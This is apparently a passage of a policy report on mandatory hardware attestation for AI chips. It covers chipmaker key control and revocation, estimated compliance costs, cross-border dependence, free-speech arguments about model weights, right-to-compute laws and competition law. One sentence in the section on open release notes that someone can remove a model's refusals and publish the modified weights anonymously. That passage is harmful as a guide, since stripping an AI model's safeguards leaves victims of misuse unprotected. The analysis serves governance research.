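| AI chips | The chip's designer | Nvidia probably supplies more than half of the world's AI computing power |
| Server processors | Mainly Intel and AMD | AMD has 35.5% of the x86 market and Intel nearly all the rest |
| Phones | Google or Apple | Their systems run nearly every smartphone, with Android on about seven in ten |

The AMD figure comes from *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) and covers x86 processors, the most common kind in servers. Epoch AI tracks AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's capacity. Google and Amazon also own many of the chips they design, so a regulator checking those chips would rely on a key held by the company it was checking.

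Nvidia runs three services for checking its data-center chips. One verifies the evidence a chip sends, another supplies the expected measurements for firmware and drivers, and the third reports whether a chip's certificate is still valid. A verifier from another company may still rely on Nvidia. Intel's service can check an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU together, but Intel says it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and passes on Nvidia's signed answer.

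### Admitting, refusing and revoking

Nvidia admits a chip by certifying the chip's key, and it can also decide who may use the checking services. Nvidia's *API Documentation* says that people without an enterprise license may use them only to develop a confidential computing service, not to offer one commercially. In 2025 Nvidia announced that users would soon also need a key from an Nvidia account, a change it said was meant to improve reliability and security.

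Nvidia can refuse a chip by not publishing expected measurements for the software the chip runs. Customers who build their own verifier can accept other measurements, and the IETF, the internet standards body, describes how anyone can download Nvidia's list as a starting point. Most customers will probably use the list unchanged, just as many banks rely on Google's judgement about phones.

Revocation is the most drastic power. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in a GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the owner stop using the device or software and replace it. Revoking a certificate higher in the chain would affect every chip below it. Today a revoked GPU can still run any model, but it can't prove its state to a confidential-computing customer. If a law required that proof for ordinary use, revocation would make the chip nearly worthless to its owner.

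Nvidia needs this power to block stolen keys. But in the short newsletter *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, Patel fears that a few manufacturers could become permanent gatekeepers. Patel suggests that RISC-V, an open processor design, might offer a way around them. It would help only if verifiers accepted the key of the new manufacturer making the chips.

### The argument for concentrated control

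Concentration among chip suppliers would also make a mandate enforceable. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the flexHEG design, calls AI chips a natural place for governance because so few companies supply them. If 50 companies made comparable chips, a regulator would have to persuade or compel all 50.

Petrie and colleagues also point out that a government could control AI without new hardware by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and ordering them to watch their customers. A chip that enforced a rule locally might reveal less about them. The comparison is fair, but it omits how easily a government could extend the hardware rule. Watching more customers takes more staff, while a firmware update could apply a new restriction to every chip at once.

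Open release gives power to people who may be even less accountable than a chipmaker like Nvidia, which has to answer to courts, shareholders and Congress. Someone can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified version anonymously, and victims of its misuse may never find anyone to sue. The industry letter published by Microsoft acknowledges that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

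The letter nevertheless opposes concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models, because each would be a "single point of failure". Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon signed it. Their argument applies equally to the signing keys they would hold under a mandate, since one stolen or misused root key could affect millions of chips.

### What compliance might cost

A location check would add little burden for anyone who only runs or modifies models, but requiring approval for each model would add much more.

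The table gives illustrative estimates for that stricter rule. It assumes that a data-center GPU costs $30,000 and that the added security hardware raises the price by 2%, the top of the range Petrie and Aarne guessed operators would ordinarily tolerate. It also assumes that the regulator charges for one day of a reviewer's time per model, which is about $1,100 based on 220 working days a year and the $240,000 annual cost that the Congressional Budget Office used for export-control staff.

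| Estimated yearly cost | Large laboratory | University group | Single modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs bought | 100,000 | 64 | None (rents them) |
| Added hardware cost | $60 million | $38,000 | A small rise in rent |
| Versions needing approval | 20 | 200 | 15 |
| Approval fees | $22,000 | $220,000 | $16,500 |

The laboratory would pay the most for approvals, but they would be a trivial part of its budget. The university would pay nearly six times as much for approvals as for hardware, because experiments produce many versions that nobody else will use.

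A person modifying a model alone would face the largest increase relative to the cost of the work. The fine-tuning job described earlier took about 22 minutes on eight H100s, which would cost roughly $9 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Getting the result approved would cost more than 100 times as much. These estimates leave out legal advice and waiting time, which would also be harder for individuals to bear.

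### Dependence between countries

Most countries would hold none of the keys. Suppose a hospital in Brazil runs a Chinese open model on Nvidia chips. The Chinese developer cannot switch off the hospital's copy, but under a chip mandate an American company could stop it from running by revoking the chips' certificates.

The US government could order Nvidia to stop verifying chips in a particular country, even if the models running there had no connection with the United States. It could do this through an export order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. No government is known to have given a chipmaker such an order.

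China could respond by requiring its own root of trust on Huawei's chips. Other countries might then have to choose a side or maintain two sets of hardware.

The voting system that Petrie and colleagues propose for flexHEG would stop one government from changing the rules alone, but countries outside the group would have no vote. To know whether the open-source design had hidden functions, those countries would need engineers able to check it or someone else's audit that they trusted.

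### Whether model weights are speech

In the United States, developers and users might challenge a mandate on First Amendment free speech grounds. Courts have long accepted that computer code can be speech, but they disagree about when it is.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026), Judge Krause reviewed three older cases on whether code is protected speech. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as expressive because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it has no legal force. *Junger* (2000) protected source code more broadly. *Corley* (2001), which upheld the ban on the DVD program DeCSS, protected code as communication between programmers but not as instructions to a computer.

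The new case concerned files for 3D-printing guns. Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone seeking protection must show what the code communicates, to whom, and how people use it. The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the publisher's complaint gave too little detail.

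The publisher, Defense Distributed (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered without further evidence of expressiveness. New Jersey declined to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

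Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights mainly instruct machines, and that even a skilled engineer cannot read their meaning from billions of numbers. Another essay, in Lawfare, argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech because of how developers make them and what they contain.

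Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, particularly under the Third Circuit's test. Researchers learn from studying weights, but people can also learn about a padlock by taking it apart, and that does not make the padlock speech. No appeals court is known to have ruled on weights.

A chip mandate would also restrict running a model, which could raise a stronger objection than restricting its publication. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to use a model even if its weights are not speech, just as the government could not ban a video game on the grounds that its machine code is not speech. The outcome would probably depend on the rule, since a limit on the number of connected chips would be easier to defend than a rule that approved models according to the opinions they expressed.

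Compulsory attestation might also raise a First Amendment problem, because the government would be requiring owners to make statements about their machines. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the amendment. Courts have not ruled on whether that argument applies to a signed hardware report.

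### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first law of its kind, limits government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. Where such restrictions infringe rights to property and free expression, they must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The definition of computing resources includes hardware, software and machine learning, so the law could make it hard for Montana to require approval for models on private computers.

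The Act applies only to state and local government, so it would not stop a chipmaker or bank from requiring attestation. It does not override federal law. The state could justify some restrictions on harmful deepfakes, because the Act lists protection from them as a compelling interest.

Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that prevents local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. In New Hampshire, a right-to-compute bill passed the House, but the Senate sent it for further study in May 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's record of *relative to the right to compute* (2026). In June, an Ohio House committee approved an amended bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

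Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that these laws also make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI as large companies build data centers. A law that protects someone running a model at home may therefore also protect those companies.

### Access to attestation under competition law

Competition law could help when a company uses attestation to exclude rivals. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google and Apple to let other companies' services and devices work with features of their phone systems, subject to proportionate security measures. This requirement might help the maker of an app that needs attestation. Whether it would help a rival operating system such as GrapheneOS is less clear, because it concerns products that work with Google's or Apple's own system. The Act does not regulate AI chips, so it does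 not cover Nvidia's attestation services.

The EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position could apply to Nvidia. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google's refusal to make a car-charging app work with Android Auto could be an abuse, even though the app could survive without Android Auto. The court allowed companies to refuse when access would endanger security. A hosting company that Nvidia refused to verify could cite this ruling, but it would have to prove that Nvidia was dominant, and Nvidia would probably argue that the refusal protected its customers.

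American antitrust law is less promising because courts rarely order a company to deal with its competitors. A mandate could also weaken a case in either place, since the company could say it was only doing what the law required. No published decision appears to have settled when a company must give competitors access to attestation.

### Conditions that would leave room for open models

Some proposals would limit the power of whoever holds the keys. Existing systems give some indication of how these limits would work.

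| Condition | What it protects | What enforcement it weakens | Has it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent roots | Owners whom one company refuses | Every check, if one root is careless | Yes, for websites, with serious failures |
| Public verifier software | Owners who need to know why a check failed | Very little | Yes, for Android key attestation |
| Owner-controlled keys | Modified software and models | Checks on dishonest owners | Yes, for Secure Boot on many PCs |
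| Anonymous proofs | Privacy about who owns a machine | Tracing offenders and counting one owner's chips | Millions of TPMs support them |
| Size thresholds | Students, hobbyists and small companies | Control of small models and divided work | Partly, in the EU's AI Act |
| Research exemptions | People who study or test models | Checks on people who pose as researchers | Partly, in US copyright law |
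| Appeal against revocation | Owners whose chips fail by mistake | Quick action against stolen keys | In court, but slowly |
| Expiry dates | Everyone, from rules that outlast their purpose | Long-term deterrence | Sometimes, for surveillance laws |

Attestation could have several root authorities, as the web does. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so a website refused by one can try another. But in 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created false certificates for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, while sites that used other authorities kept working. This would be harder with chips, because a new authority would need the manufacturer's help to know which keys were in genuine hardware.

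Public verifier software lets an owner repeat a failed check, but the relying party still chooses which list to accept. Owner-controlled keys give the owner more freedom. A hospital could sign its own fine-tuned model and have its servers reject everything else. Those keys would be useless to a government that suspected the hospital, because the hospital would control what passes the check. Schoen's owner override would have defeated copy protection for the same reason.

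Protecting privacy can make revocation less precise. To prevent tracking, Android's rules have allowed manufacturers to put the same attestation key in batches of 100,000 phones. If someone extracts the key from one phone and Google revokes it, the other phones in the batch may fail the check too. Direct anonymous attestation avoids this problem, but a verifier can't reject a secret stolen from a TPM until it learns what the secret is.

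**Size thresholds.** Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting small groups of chips from other rules, provided they exchange data with outside machines only slowly. They see little point in setting the size limit below what people could build from unrestricted chips.

A limit of 64 H100s, for example, would allow enough chips to run Kimi K3 or any of its derivatives. At the speed assumed earlier, those 64 chips would take more than 12 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule could therefore restrict the largest training runs while still letting people run existing open models, but it would do nothing about misuse of those models. Developers might also get around it by training parts of a model separately, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge.

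The DMCA's exemptions let people bypass digital locks for some security research, but in 2024 regulators rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and other problems in generative AI. A research exemption in an AI chip rule would have to define who counts as a researcher. Limiting it to universities would exclude independent researchers, while accepting anyone's word would make it easy to abuse.

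A right of appeal is worth little if the chip stays off throughout a long case. A federal court took almost six months to overturn the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won*. The dispute continued after the ruling. A university could lose a year's research during a case that long, and few individuals could afford the lawyers. Keeping the chip on during an appeal would let the research continue, but it would also let someone with a stolen key keep using the chip.

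Congress has put expiry dates on some surveillance powers. It repeatedly renewed the Patriot Act section that let investigators collect business records, then let it lapse in 2020. An expiring rule would free a chip's owner unless lawmakers renewed it, but an expiring license would stop the chip from working unless someone renewed the license.

As a partial remedy for chips that need regular updates, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners always return to a permanent set of minimal rules, such as a limit on the number of connected chips. This would stop a future government from using updates to impose whatever it liked on existing hardware, but it would also let owners escape any later rule, including one that had become necessary.
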